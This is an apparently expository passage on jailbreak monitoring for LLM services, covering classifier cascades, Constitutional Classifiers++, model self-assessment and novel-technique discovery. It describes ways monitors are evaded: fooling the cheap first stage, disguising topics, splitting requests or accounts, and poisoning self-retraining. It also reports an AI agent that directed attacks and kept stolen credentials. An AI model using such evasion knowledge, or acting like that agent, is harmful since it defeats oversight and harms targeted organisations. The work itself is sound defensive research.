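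A developer can measure this overlap without reading any conversations by running both classifiers on the same traffic and counting the flags they share. Two independent classifiers with the example's error rates would share about 82 flags a day, or 0.8% of the first one's total. The second classifier in the table keeps 2.8% of the first one's flags, and the worse version keeps 20.6%. Both figures are above 0.8%, which implies some overlap in mistakes.

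To reduce the overlap, the developer can give the second classifier different information or have it answer a different question. If the first reads the user's prompt to find attempts, the second can read the reply to check whether the attempt worked. In the earlier illustration, where half the false positives were failed attempts, a second check that recognised every refusal would remove 5,000 flags a day. It would not remove the flags on thriller writers, because the model was right to help them.

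A second check can increase false positives, depending on how the developer connects it to the first. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes in more detail the small cybersecurity model whose two thresholds appeared earlier. The model classifies a request quickly from its own internal activity, and when that result is uncertain, it writes out an answer instead.

| Method | Recall on harmful requests | False-positive rate |
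|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Written answer alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Fast check, then a written answer if uncertain | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The combination wrongly flagged about 31 of the 210 harmless requests, compared with 14 for the fast check alone, so the written answers must have added flags as well as removing them. In a cascade where the second classifier can only remove flags, neither the false-positive rate nor recall can rise. The paper also reports tasks on which combining the two methods beat either one alone, and attributes those gains to the methods making mistakes on different cases.

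### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's researchers tested cascades before putting one into production. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) used their strongest classifier as the second stage and compared several first stages that needed less computation. The best of these reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

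At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, even though the weaker classifier only decides which conversations the strong one scores. The researchers think the two made uncorrelated errors, so the weaker one removed many conversations that the strong one would have wrongly flagged. For example, suppose the strong classifier alone would flag 90 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless conversations. If the errors were independent, a first stage that passes 99% of jailbreaks and 10% of harmless conversations would leave about 89 jailbreaks and 100 harmless conversations. If the errors overlapped and the first stage passed 80% of the strong classifier's false positives, 800 harmless conversations would remain.

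*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a cascade built for Anthropic's live traffic. In the first stage, a linear probe on Claude's internal activity scores every exchange as Claude writes its reply. The probe takes almost no compute to run. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, also scores the exchange.

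Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At 10 million queries a day, the second stage would receive about 550,000 and drop about 99% of them, leaving 5,000 flags. A conversation can contain several queries, so a service with 10 million conversations a day would probably have more than 5,000 flags.

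The compute formula agrees well with their results. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the figure is about 0.055, or an eighth as much, and the researchers also report an eightfold saving. Anthropic puts the final system's extra compute at about 1%.

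Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 classifiers, but they also rebuilt the 2025 design and measured it themselves.

| System | Share of production queries flagged | Flags per 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers, as first reported | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
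| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Final system, with the probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The final system's flag rate is an eighth of the first figure, but only about a third lower than the rebuilt version's and higher than that of the cascade without a probe. These comparisons are inexact because the systems guarded different models at different times, and because Anthropic's summary describes the 2025 result as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, which isn't the same as a flag rate. The cascade therefore can't be credited with the whole drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

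These classifiers block replies automatically, so people don't have to read all 5,000 flags a day. If the example service sent that many flags to its reviewers, they would need ten days to read one day's flags. Even if those flags included all 100 successful jailbreaks, precision would be 2%.

#### Red-teaming results

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that drew out detailed answers to all eight test questions. The older pair of classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, about four times as many per attempt.

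One vulnerability is too few to settle the comparison. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the newer one would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The red-teamers in the bounty programme also don't represent the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

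Automated attacks have since become stronger. Anthropic later compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who took part in its bounties from April to September 2026, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. In all 24 combinations of question and classifier, the automated system matched or beat the best human submission. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. The hours people spent without finding a universal jailbreak are therefore a poor guide to how long a classifier would withstand an automated attack.

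#### Evidence that the probe errs differently

The researchers tested the probe and the language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used for training. The Haiku classifier's ranking of the exchanges was closer to a smaller language model's than to the probe's. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores let through fewer successful attacks than averaging any other pair they tried. Averaging the two language models' scores helped only a little.

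This is good evidence that a probe catches some attacks that a language model misses. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because all the exchanges were attempts to get dangerous information. Two classifiers can miss different attacks and still wrongly flag the same chemistry students. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

The final system keeps the probe's score after passing an exchange on, and combines the two:

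final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a simpler cascade, the second classifier decides alone, so an exchange that barely passed the first threshold is treated the same as one that scored far above it. The combined score takes that difference into account. The two classifiers also don't need to be independent, because the developer can set the combined score's threshold on real traffic, where the scores already reflect any overlap in the classifiers' mistakes.

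#### What an attacker has to beat

An attacker can defeat a cascade by fooling either stage. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an attack makes the low-compute first classifier rate a prompt harmless, the stronger second one never receives it. They hadn't tested their cascades against people trying to do this. The 2026 researchers reduced the risk in their two-model cascade by setting the first threshold low enough to send the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming to the second model. This protects against similar techniques but may not protect against new ones.

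Every added stage can also break. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. If the link between the stages failed, the second classifier would receive nothing, and the number of flags would drop just as it would if jailbreaks had become rarer. A developer should therefore record how much traffic reaches each stage and send known jailbreaks through both to check that they are flagged.

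### Screening by topic first

OpenAI's monitors for biological misuse, which the company described in 2025, also have two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first tier as a fast classifier that decides whether "the content is related to biology". A second classifier, which uses more compute, then scores only the conversations about biology. The first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' own system looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

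A topic filter raises the base rate less than a jailbreak classifier does. Suppose 2% of conversations concern biology and every biological jailbreak is among them. Filtering by topic would then raise the base rate 50-fold, compared with 840-fold for the example's first classifier. The second classifier would also receive 200,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them from students, patients and scientists.

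A topic is often easier to recognise than a jailbreak. An attacker may use an unfamiliar technique, but a useful reply about a pathogen will usually be about biology. The topic filter might therefore flag novel jailbreaks that a classifier trained on past attacks would miss. It is weakest against attacks that disguise the subject. Anthropic's red-teamers got replies that replaced chemical names with harmless words, and someone reading such a reply without the prompt might not recognise the topic.

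### Let the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude adds a short safety assessment after each reply, can serve as another check. It takes little extra compute because it reuses Claude's processing of the conversation and adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. A separate classifier of similar ability would have to read the whole conversation again. The system runs on a large part of Claude's traffic, according to Business Today, and is available on every model since Fable 5.

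Its reported recall is 78%, or 94% for high-priority cases, at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall here means agreement with a stronger classifier. If every flag went to a person, the example service's reviewers would need 200 days to read one day's 100,000 false positives.

The same 1% false-positive rate would be excellent for a second check. If self-assessment kept 78% of the first classifier's 85 true positives and 1% of its 10,000 false positives, it would leave 66 successful jailbreaks among 166 flags, a precision of 40%. But this assumes that self-assessment is no more likely to flag the first classifier's false positives than other harmless conversations. Many of those false positives may be dual-use questions that Claude would also mark as potentially harmful, so the real precision would probably be lower.

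#### What the priority score adds

The urgency score in each assessment lets reviewers start with the most serious cases instead of reading the 100,000 flags at random. Suppose that every successful jailbreak on the example service were a high-priority case, that self-assessment caught 94 of them, and that it gave a high priority to 1 in 200 of its false positives. Reviewers would then have 594 high-priority flags a day, and 16% would be successful jailbreaks. If 1 in 20 false positives got a high priority, reviewers would have 5,000 false high-priority flags a day, and precision would be less than 2%.

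The benefit for reviewers depends mainly on the share of harmless conversations that get a high priority, which neither the 78% nor the 94% gives. A developer building a similar system should measure that share on live traffic by counting how many assessments receive each priority.

The assessment also records whether Claude refused, which may be as useful as the priority score. A developer looking for successful jailbreaks could put refused requests in a separate, slower queue. If half the first classifier's false positives were failed attempts and the refusal field were always correct, this would double the main queue's precision from 0.84% to 1.7%.

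#### Whether a fooled model can judge itself

The main objection to self-assessment is that it lacks independence. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that if a jailbreak has persuaded a model to cooperate, the model may still be persuaded when it reviews the conversation. Small separate classifiers understand less, but the attacker's prompt hasn't already worked on them. O'Shei expects companies to use both kinds of check, but offers no data for the argument.

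Mayoral-Vilches reports results from a much smaller model, with about 4 billion parameters. When asked whether it had just refused a request, the model was right 76.5% of the time and missed half of its refusals. A small probe trained on the model's internal activity was right 96.5% of the time. The information was available inside the model even when its written answer was wrong, which is a reason to run a probe alongside self-assessment. The test covered refusals, not jailbreaks, and a frontier model may judge itself far better.

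Some evidence also favours self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. The methods therefore don't all miss the same cases. These findings don't show how often self-assessment fails when a jailbreak has worked, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may miss harmful activity when users try to evade it.

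A developer could test O'Shei's concern on confirmed successful jailbreaks. The model would assess each one within its original conversation, and a fresh copy of the model would assess the same text as a transcript. If the fresh copy caught many more, the jailbreaks would be affecting the model's assessment as well as its reply.

### Use what the developer knows about the sender

A check can also draw on facts outside the conversation. After Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' exchanges, it had Claude Sonnet 5 flag high-risk transcripts. Constantin reports that 757 of the 1,197 flags came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62 from other sources.

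Knowing who sent the messages therefore removed 95% of the flags before anyone read them. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations and no clearly concerning misuse.

The excluded groups still needed checking. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have been among the 378. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 random transcripts means that up to about a tenth of that group could still have them. This may be acceptable, particularly as Anthropic says the conversations were mostly short, but most of the narrowing came from the exclusion, which was tested on only a small sample.

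Most services know less about their users than Anthropic knew about its own staff. They may know how old an account is, whether a vetted organisation runs it, and whether the model refused several similar requests just before the flagged reply. Each fact can raise or lower the odds that the flag is right. Suppose repeated refusals are five times as common before successful jailbreaks as before the cascade's false positives. For a flag that follows repeated refusals, the odds of 79 to 200 would become about 2 to 1, or a 66% chance. The developer has to measure the actual ratio among conversations that both classifiers have flagged, because people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons also get refused.

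### Two flags on the same account

A flagged conversation on the example service has a 0.84% chance of being a successful jailbreak. Suppose an account has only two conversations, both flagged, and its owner uses a jailbreak in either both or neither. If false flags were independent, the second flag would multiply the odds by another 850. Odds of 1 to 118 would become about 7 to 1, an 88% chance.

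But a thriller writer whose chapter about a poisoning was flagged yesterday will probably write another chapter today. If that chapter is flagged too, the second flag has the same innocent cause and adds very little evidence. The weight of a second flag depends on how likely a harmless user who has had one flag is to get another.

| Chance that a harmless user's second conversation gets a flag too | Chance that the account is using jailbreaks |
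|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent flags) | 88% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 1.4% |

If half of the writer's chapters trigger the classifier, two flags are barely more informative than one. The developer can estimate the chance in the left-hand column from live traffic by taking accounts with one flag and measuring what share of their next conversations the classifier flags. Nearly all of these accounts are harmless, so the estimate needs little correction for the harmful ones unless the chance is very low.

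The 88% also applies only to an account with two conversations. An account with 60 conversations in a month has 1,770 possible pairs, and both conversations in any pair could be falsely flagged. The earlier illustration of waiting for several flags can show the effect. Suppose the example service's 3,000 successful jailbreaks a month all come from 750 accounts that succeed four times each, and that a tenth of those accounts use novel techniques.

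| Flags in 30 days | Harmless accounts | Jailbreaking accounts | Share that use jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 291,000 | 740 | 0.25% |
| At least 2 | 8,500 | 712 | 7.7% |
| At least 3 | 165 | 653 | 80% |

Even if flags are independent, an account needs three in a month to justify about as much confidence as two flags in two conversations. Including the 4,700 accounts from the earlier illustration whose ordinary work triggers three flags would cut that confidence from 80% to about 12%.

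The calculations above can justify reading more of an account's conversations, but they rarely justify closing the account. A reviewer can quickly tell when several flags come from the same novel. Stronger evidence would be a text classifier's flag on one conversation and a self-assessment indicating harmful help in another conversation, on an unrelated subject.

#### After one confirmed jailbreak

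Once a reviewer has confirmed one successful jailbreak, the base rate for the account's other conversations is much higher than for the whole service. In the illustration, an account with four successful jailbreaks in 60 conversations has three among the other 59, or about 1 in 20, which is around 5,000 times the base rate for the whole service. Another flag on the same account would then have about a 98% chance of being right.

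A reviewer who read all 59 conversations would find the three other jailbreaks, reading about 20 conversations for each, compared with 119 for random flags from the loose threshold. The reviewer would also find jailbreaks that the classifier hadn't flagged. But reading all 59 exposes much more of one person's private conversations, which is another reason to have a second reviewer check the first confirmation.

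The benefit depends on how many jailbreaks come from the same accounts. If each successful jailbreak came from a different account, confirming one would give no reason to suspect the account's other conversations. The figure of four successes per account comes from WildChat's visitors, who may not be typical. An attacker who knows that a service links conversations can also spread them across several accounts, which would weaken the evidence for each one.

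### Monitoring across requests

Some misuse can't be found in any single conversation, however many classifiers score it, because a user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. In it, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions.

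In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for such patterns among business customers whose data Anthropic doesn't retain. Earlier safeguards for these customers screened each request separately. The new system analyses stored conversations together and also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended.

The conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's staff can't read them. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", a record without the prompts or replies, for the customer's security team to investigate. False alarms therefore go to the customer's staff, who may know that a flagged agent was running an authorised security test, which Anthropic's reviewers could not have known. But a customer's staff will rarely see enough real attacks to learn what one looks like,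 and a customer who is the attacker has no reason to investigate.

Help Net Security gives no error rates for the system, but customers can estimate the workload by scaling down the example service. With the example classifier's error rates, a company with 10,000 conversations a day would get ten false alarms a day and one true detection about every 12 days. That is few enough to read, but precision would still be 0.84%, and it could be lower because the company's employees may attempt jailbreaks less often than the public does.

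## Find new jailbreaks among the flags

Each day, the cascade finds most of the example service's jailbreaks that use known techniques, but only 2 of the 10 that use new ones. Those 10 are important despite their small number, because a new technique can work for everyone who learns it until the developer notices and responds.

### What the flags contain

Most flags come from harmless conversations that look like jailbreaks. Thriller writers ask how a character would poison someone, security staff paste in malware they are analysing, and biology students ask about pathogens. Piet and colleagues read through similar material when they searched about 19,700 WildChat prompts for hidden jailbreaks. They ran the prompts through a small model, used a toxicity filter to pick out the roughly 1,200 that drew a harmful-looking reply, and read all of those. Only 54 (4.5%) were jailbreaks.

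Failed attempts are probably the next largest group. Many will be copies of old prompts that people find online after the developer has trained the model to resist them. New attempts usually fail too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports success rates between 9.4% and 17.2% in a red-teaming challenge, depending on the jailbreak family. Just over half of the dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario, so the most common kind of attempt in the challenge resembles ordinary creative writing.

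Some of the jailbreak attempts come from testers, as many of the flags did in Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations. Others come from a few persistent users, as in WildChat.

Suppose that 3,000 of the example service's 10,000 false positives are failed jailbreak attempts. Earlier examples assumed 5,000, and nobody has published a real figure.

| Flagged conversations | Number a day |
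|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes | 7,000 |
| Failed attempts | 3,000 |
| Successful jailbreaks, known technique | 81 |
| Successful jailbreaks, novel technique | 4 |

### One queue, three precisions

The precision of this queue depends on what the reviewers are looking for.

| What counts as a positive | Flags a day | Precision | Found in 500 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any jailbreak attempt | 3,085 | 30.6% | 153 |
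| A successful jailbreak | 85 | 0.84% | 4.2 |
| A novel jailbreak | 4 | 0.04% | 0.2 |

A team that warns or bans persistent attackers can work with 30.6% precision. A team looking for new techniques would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen flags for each new technique it found. If 5,000 of the false positives were failed attempts, the first precision would rise to 50.4% and the other two would stay the same.

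Matching flags against a library of recorded jailbreak prompts would remove many of the copies. Suppose it removed 2,500 failed attempts and 70 known-technique successes. Reviewers would still read about 1,900 flags for each novel jailbreak, because the 7,000 harmless look-alikes would remain. Matching works much better after the cascade's second classifier has removed most of the look-alikes. If 70 of the cascade's 77 known-technique jailbreaks matched the library, 209 flags would be left, 2 of them novel jailbreaks, or about 1 in 105. The matched conversations still need a response, but they can go into a separate queue.

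### How long a new technique goes unnoticed

Suppose people use a new technique successfully k times a day, and each use has a chance q that the classifier flags it and a reviewer reads it. Let N be the average number of uses up to and including the first one that a reviewer reads. The first use always counts, and with chance 1 − q nobody reads it and the wait starts again, so

N = 1 + (1 − q) × N

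which gives N = 1/q. At k uses a day, the expected wait is

1 ÷ (k × q) days

With the loose threshold and 500 random reviews, q is 40% × 500 ÷ 10,085, or about 2%.

| Successful uses a day | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 every 10 days | 500 days |
| 1 | 50 days |
| 10 | 5 days |
| 100 | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | About an hour |

In every row, a technique is used about 50 times before discovery. A popular technique reaches that number quickly, while a rare one can take months. Screening therefore tends to find widespread techniques sooner than it finds a careful person working alone.

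The wait also varies a lot. The chance that reviewers miss all of the first n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ. A technique used once a day has a 50% chance of going undetected for 34 days and a 5% chance of going undetected for 148. Someone who uses a private technique four times and stops has about an 8% chance of being found.

Persistent misuse is easier to find. Anthropic assumed in its 2025 safeguards report that a person without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to develop a weapon. If each query were a separate conversation with a 2% chance of review, reviewers would have a 38% chance of reading at least one of 24 queries, and a 77% chance with 72 queries. If all the queries were in one long conversation, the chance could be as low as 2%.

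### Where the estimate can go wrong

The formula assumes that every use of a technique has the same, independent chance of being flagged. In practice, a classifier may flag nearly every use of one technique and almost no uses of another. Suppose the example classifier's 40% recall on novel jailbreaks means that it always flags four techniques in ten and never flags the other six. If each technique is used once a day, reviewers would find each of the four after about 20 days on average, and would never find the other six. A developer who knew only the average recall would expect each of the ten to take about 50 days to find.

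Such gaps are realistic. One detector in *Beyond AUROC* caught 0.2% of a jailbreak family. With that recall and 500 random reviews, a technique would be used about 10,000 times before a reviewer read a conversation containing it.

The reviewing policy also changes q. If reviewers read every flag from the strict threshold, which has 1% recall on novel jailbreaks, the wait at one use a day doubles to 100 days. If they read every flag from the cascade, which keeps 2 of the 10 novel jailbreaks, the wait falls to 5 days. That improvement depends on the assumption that the second classifier keeps half of the novel jailbreaks it receives.

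The rate of use also rarely stays constant. If a technique starts at one use a day and doubles every week, it reaches 50 total uses after about 18 days, when people are using it about six times a day.

The formula also counts a technique as found once somebody reads one use of it. But a reviewer may not realise that the jailbreak worked, or may file it under an old role-play family. If reviewers recognise only one novel jailbreak in four, every wait in the table is four times as long. Judging that an alert is real is easier than explaining why, as Moosmann and colleagues found with security analysts.

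A developer can help reviewers spot new jailbreaks by giving them a catalogue of recorded techniques and asking which one each successful jailbreak uses, with "none of these" as an option. The developer could then measure how often reviewers notice something new by planting jailbreaks from a family that the catalogue omits.

### Recognising an unfamiliar technique

Some automated methods look for new techniques directly. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring works in three steps.

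1. A toxicity filter selects conversations in which the model's reply looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the wording around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same wording and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, it marks the wording as a jailbreak.

The researchers tested this on prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, active monitoring detected 51% for one method and 79% for the other. The detector they retrained weekly caught 10% and 14%.

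Active monitoring misses jailbreaks that work for only one request and those whose harmful replies the toxicity filter doesn't detect. It may also miss a jailbreak that works on a frontier model but not on the small test model. Its false positives include harmful requests that the model answered without a jailbreak, and harmless prompts that mention wounds or abuse. Both are probably common among the example service's flags, so a second check on those flags would probably have a higher false-positive rate than the 1% that Piet and colleagues measured.

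Conversations where the two detectors disagree are a good place to look for new techniques. Of the jailbreaks the retrained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Self-assessment could provide another comparison, since Anthropic reports that it has revealed misuse the company's other methods missed.

Other methods look for a change across many attack prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called Persist-3. It compares each prompt's effect on the protected model's internal activity with stored examples of every known attack method, and calculates how unusual the prompt would be for each method. It averages each method's results over the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits badly three times in a row. Each decision therefore uses at most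 the last 12 prompts.

The researchers treated each of eleven attack methods in turn as unknown. They built streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the unknown method halfway through, and counted how often an alarm followed the switch.

| Method | Alarms after a switch to an unknown attack | Alarms after a switch between known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 46% | 0.6% |
| A method that accumulates evidence over the whole stream | 65% | 0.3% |

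Neither method raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams that came from a single known attack. Most of the unknown attacks that Persist-3 missed resembled a known one. A classifier trained on known attacks is more likely to flag such prompts, though reviewers may file them under the wrong technique.

Qian and colleagues also replayed stored attacks to see how much their methods would add to an existing detector. One detector blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding the accumulating method raised it to 49.7%. These additions also sent 8% to 11% more of the prompts for stricter review.

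These streams contained only attack prompts. In the example service's queue, seven in ten flags are harmless, and novel jailbreaks are scattered among the rest. The developer would first have to remove the harmless conversations and perhaps group the others by account. An account with four successful jailbreaks a month, as in the earlier illustration, might take months to produce 12 prompts unless it also had many failed attempts.

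### When people find the technique first

The Chinese security company Sangfor relies on its security staff to find new jailbreak techniques. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated its commercial guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts and replies, since April 2026. The staff collect new techniques from customers' reports, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums. The researchers consider automatic detection unreliable because new techniques vary so much.

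The system automates part of the search for new kinds of harmful content. It measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar examples in the guardrail's training data. It keeps the conversations that are further away than 99% of training examples are from their own nearest neighbours, then groups similar ones together. Staff see a group only once it has at least 30 conversations.

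On the example service, this filter would keep about 100,000 conversations a day even if live traffic closely resembled the training data. The minimum of 30 keeps the results manageable by dropping isolated oddities. But if a developer used the same rule to find jailbreaks, a technique used once a day would take at least a month to qualify, and one that a careful person used only ten times would never qualify.

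Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks outside its own traffic. According to its 2025 safeguards report, it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers, and hired companies to watch public forums and black markets for others. These sources can reveal a technique before anyone uses it on the service, so the waiting-time formula doesn't apply to them. They can still miss a technique if its owner never shares or sells it.

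### From a few examples to a new classifier

Once reviewers have found a technique, the developer can train the classifier to recognise it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested retraining on variations that a language model generates from a few observed jailbreaks. This substantially reduced the success of both familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. When Anthropic tried the approach on its red-teaming data, the classifier flagged 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. The company thought that adding harmless biology examples to the training data would probably fix this.

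A few examples of a new jailbreak can be enough to improve a detector. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that accept images on a new attack spread over several messages. The detectors failed when they had no examples of the attack, but improved dramatically with 5 to 10. Reviewers who read random flags and find one example per 50 uses would see the fifth only after about 250 uses. After finding the first, they should therefore search stored conversations for similar wording and read the same account's other flagged conversations.

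Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to update its guardrail for a new threat, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours with the company's manual process. Language models write about 4,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless, and the system checks them before retraining the guardrail. When the threat is a new technique, the harmless examples use the same style as the attack, so the guardrail doesn't treat the style itself as dangerous.

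Role-play jailbreaks show why the harmless examples matter. The original guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts in the researchers' test, but it also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After training on the new examples, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Even that lower rate could burden a large service. If 1% of the example service's conversations were harmless role-play, the guardrail would produce about 1,700 false positives a day from role-play alone.

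From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without returning them to staff. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues judged success by scores on test sets, so these results don't measure how many attacks still got through on live traffic.

Fast retraining helps most with popular techniques. Responding in 16 hours instead of 90 would prevent about 3,100 uses of a technique that appears 1,000 times a day, but only about three uses of one that appears once a day. The developer would also wait 50 days to first discover the rarer technique. To stop rare techniques sooner, the developer has to improve detection.

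In 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models would be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. The forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly the company finds and fixes them. If one appeared every 30 days, for example, Anthropic would have to find and fix each within three days to stay at one day in ten.

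### Retraining on reviewed flags

Reviewers see only what the classifier flagged, so retraining on their decisions is subject to the selective sampling that Lykouris and Weng describe. With the strict threshold, a month of reviews on the example service would find 1,620 successful jailbreaks, of which only about 3 would be novel. Retraining on them would mostly make the classifier better at recognising techniques it already catches. Precision could rise while recall on novel jailbreaks fell, and the reviewed flags would show only the rise in precision.

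Mistaken labels can make this worse. If a reviewer marks a novel jailbreak as harmless, retraining teaches the classifier to miss that technique. With about three novel examples a month, one or two mistakes could cancel out the correct labels. Treating unflagged conversations as harmless is also risky near the threshold. In the earlier illustration of score bands, the 100,000 conversations just below the threshold included 10 successful jailbreaks a day. Retraining with all of those conversations labeled harmless would teach the classifier to miss those jailbreaks.

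#### JailbreaksOverTime

Piet and colleagues tested how well a detector works when trained on its own labels. Their data set, JailbreaksOverTime, has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, choosing ten a day based on the prompts' popularity and how fast they were gaining votes. The other 900 came from forums and similar sites, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

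The researchers trained a detector on one month of human-labelled data, then retrained it each week on its own labels for the new prompts. Over the whole period, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as a detector retrained on human labels for every prompt. A detector they did not retrain caught 95.8%.

Self-training needed a good start. This table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

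| Detector | One week of human labels at the start | One month of human labels at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With only a week of labels, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged detector caught 98.0%.

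The choice of conversations for retraining mattered too. When the researchers started with a month of labels but retrained each week only on the 10% of prompts that the detector was least sure about, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 96.8%, compared with 98.0% with no retraining. Reviewed flags are selected differently, but the result suggests that retraining only on the cases that seem most informative can lower recall.

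Jailbreaks made up about one prompt in six in this data, which makes self-training much easier than it would be on a real service. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would label about 20 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, along with nearly 3,900 real ones. At the same rate, the example classifier would produce 10,000 wrong labels and 85 correct ones every day. Retraining on those labels would train it to flag thriller writers as attackers. Even at the strict threshold, 88% of flags would be wrong, so people would have to check the labels before retraining.

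The jailbreaks in this data also changed slowly, and all of them work in a single message. The retrained detector's recall on the two unfamiliar attack methods, 10% and 14%, is a better guide to how it would handle a sudden change.

#### Keeping the labels useful

A developer can reduce the feedback problem by recording whether each conversation entered the training set through a high score, random sampling, a user report or red-teaming. The developer can then give extra weight to random samples and to red-teamers' new techniques. Reviewers also need an "unsure" label, so that the classifier doesn't learn from guesses. Testing on jailbreak families held out of training can show whether retraining is lowering recall on unfamiliar techniques.

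Human confirmation also protects against manipulation. An attacker who knew the classifier retrained on its own decisions could send many conversations designed to shift those decisions. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before retraining starts, and Ming and colleagues say the company keeps this step partly because it makes the system hard to poison.

### Which new jailbreaks matter

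A novel technique that gets the model to write an explicit story may need no urgent response, while one that produces working attack tools does. Anthropic's draft severity scale offers a way to rank them, although it covers only cybersecurity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade combines four scores:

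- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a minimum grade. The company might raise the grade if the jailbreak had no quick fix or had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

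Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in common logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021 would count as severe, because the company assumes that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer should therefore record the date of each grade and the tools used for comparison.

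A reviewer can save time by judging capability gain first, since many successful jailbreaks produce nothing that an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Techniques that are hard to obtain score low on discoverability, but they also tend to have few users, so screening is slow to find them. If one turns up in live traffic, somebody already has it, and the developer should find out what that person did with it despite the low score.

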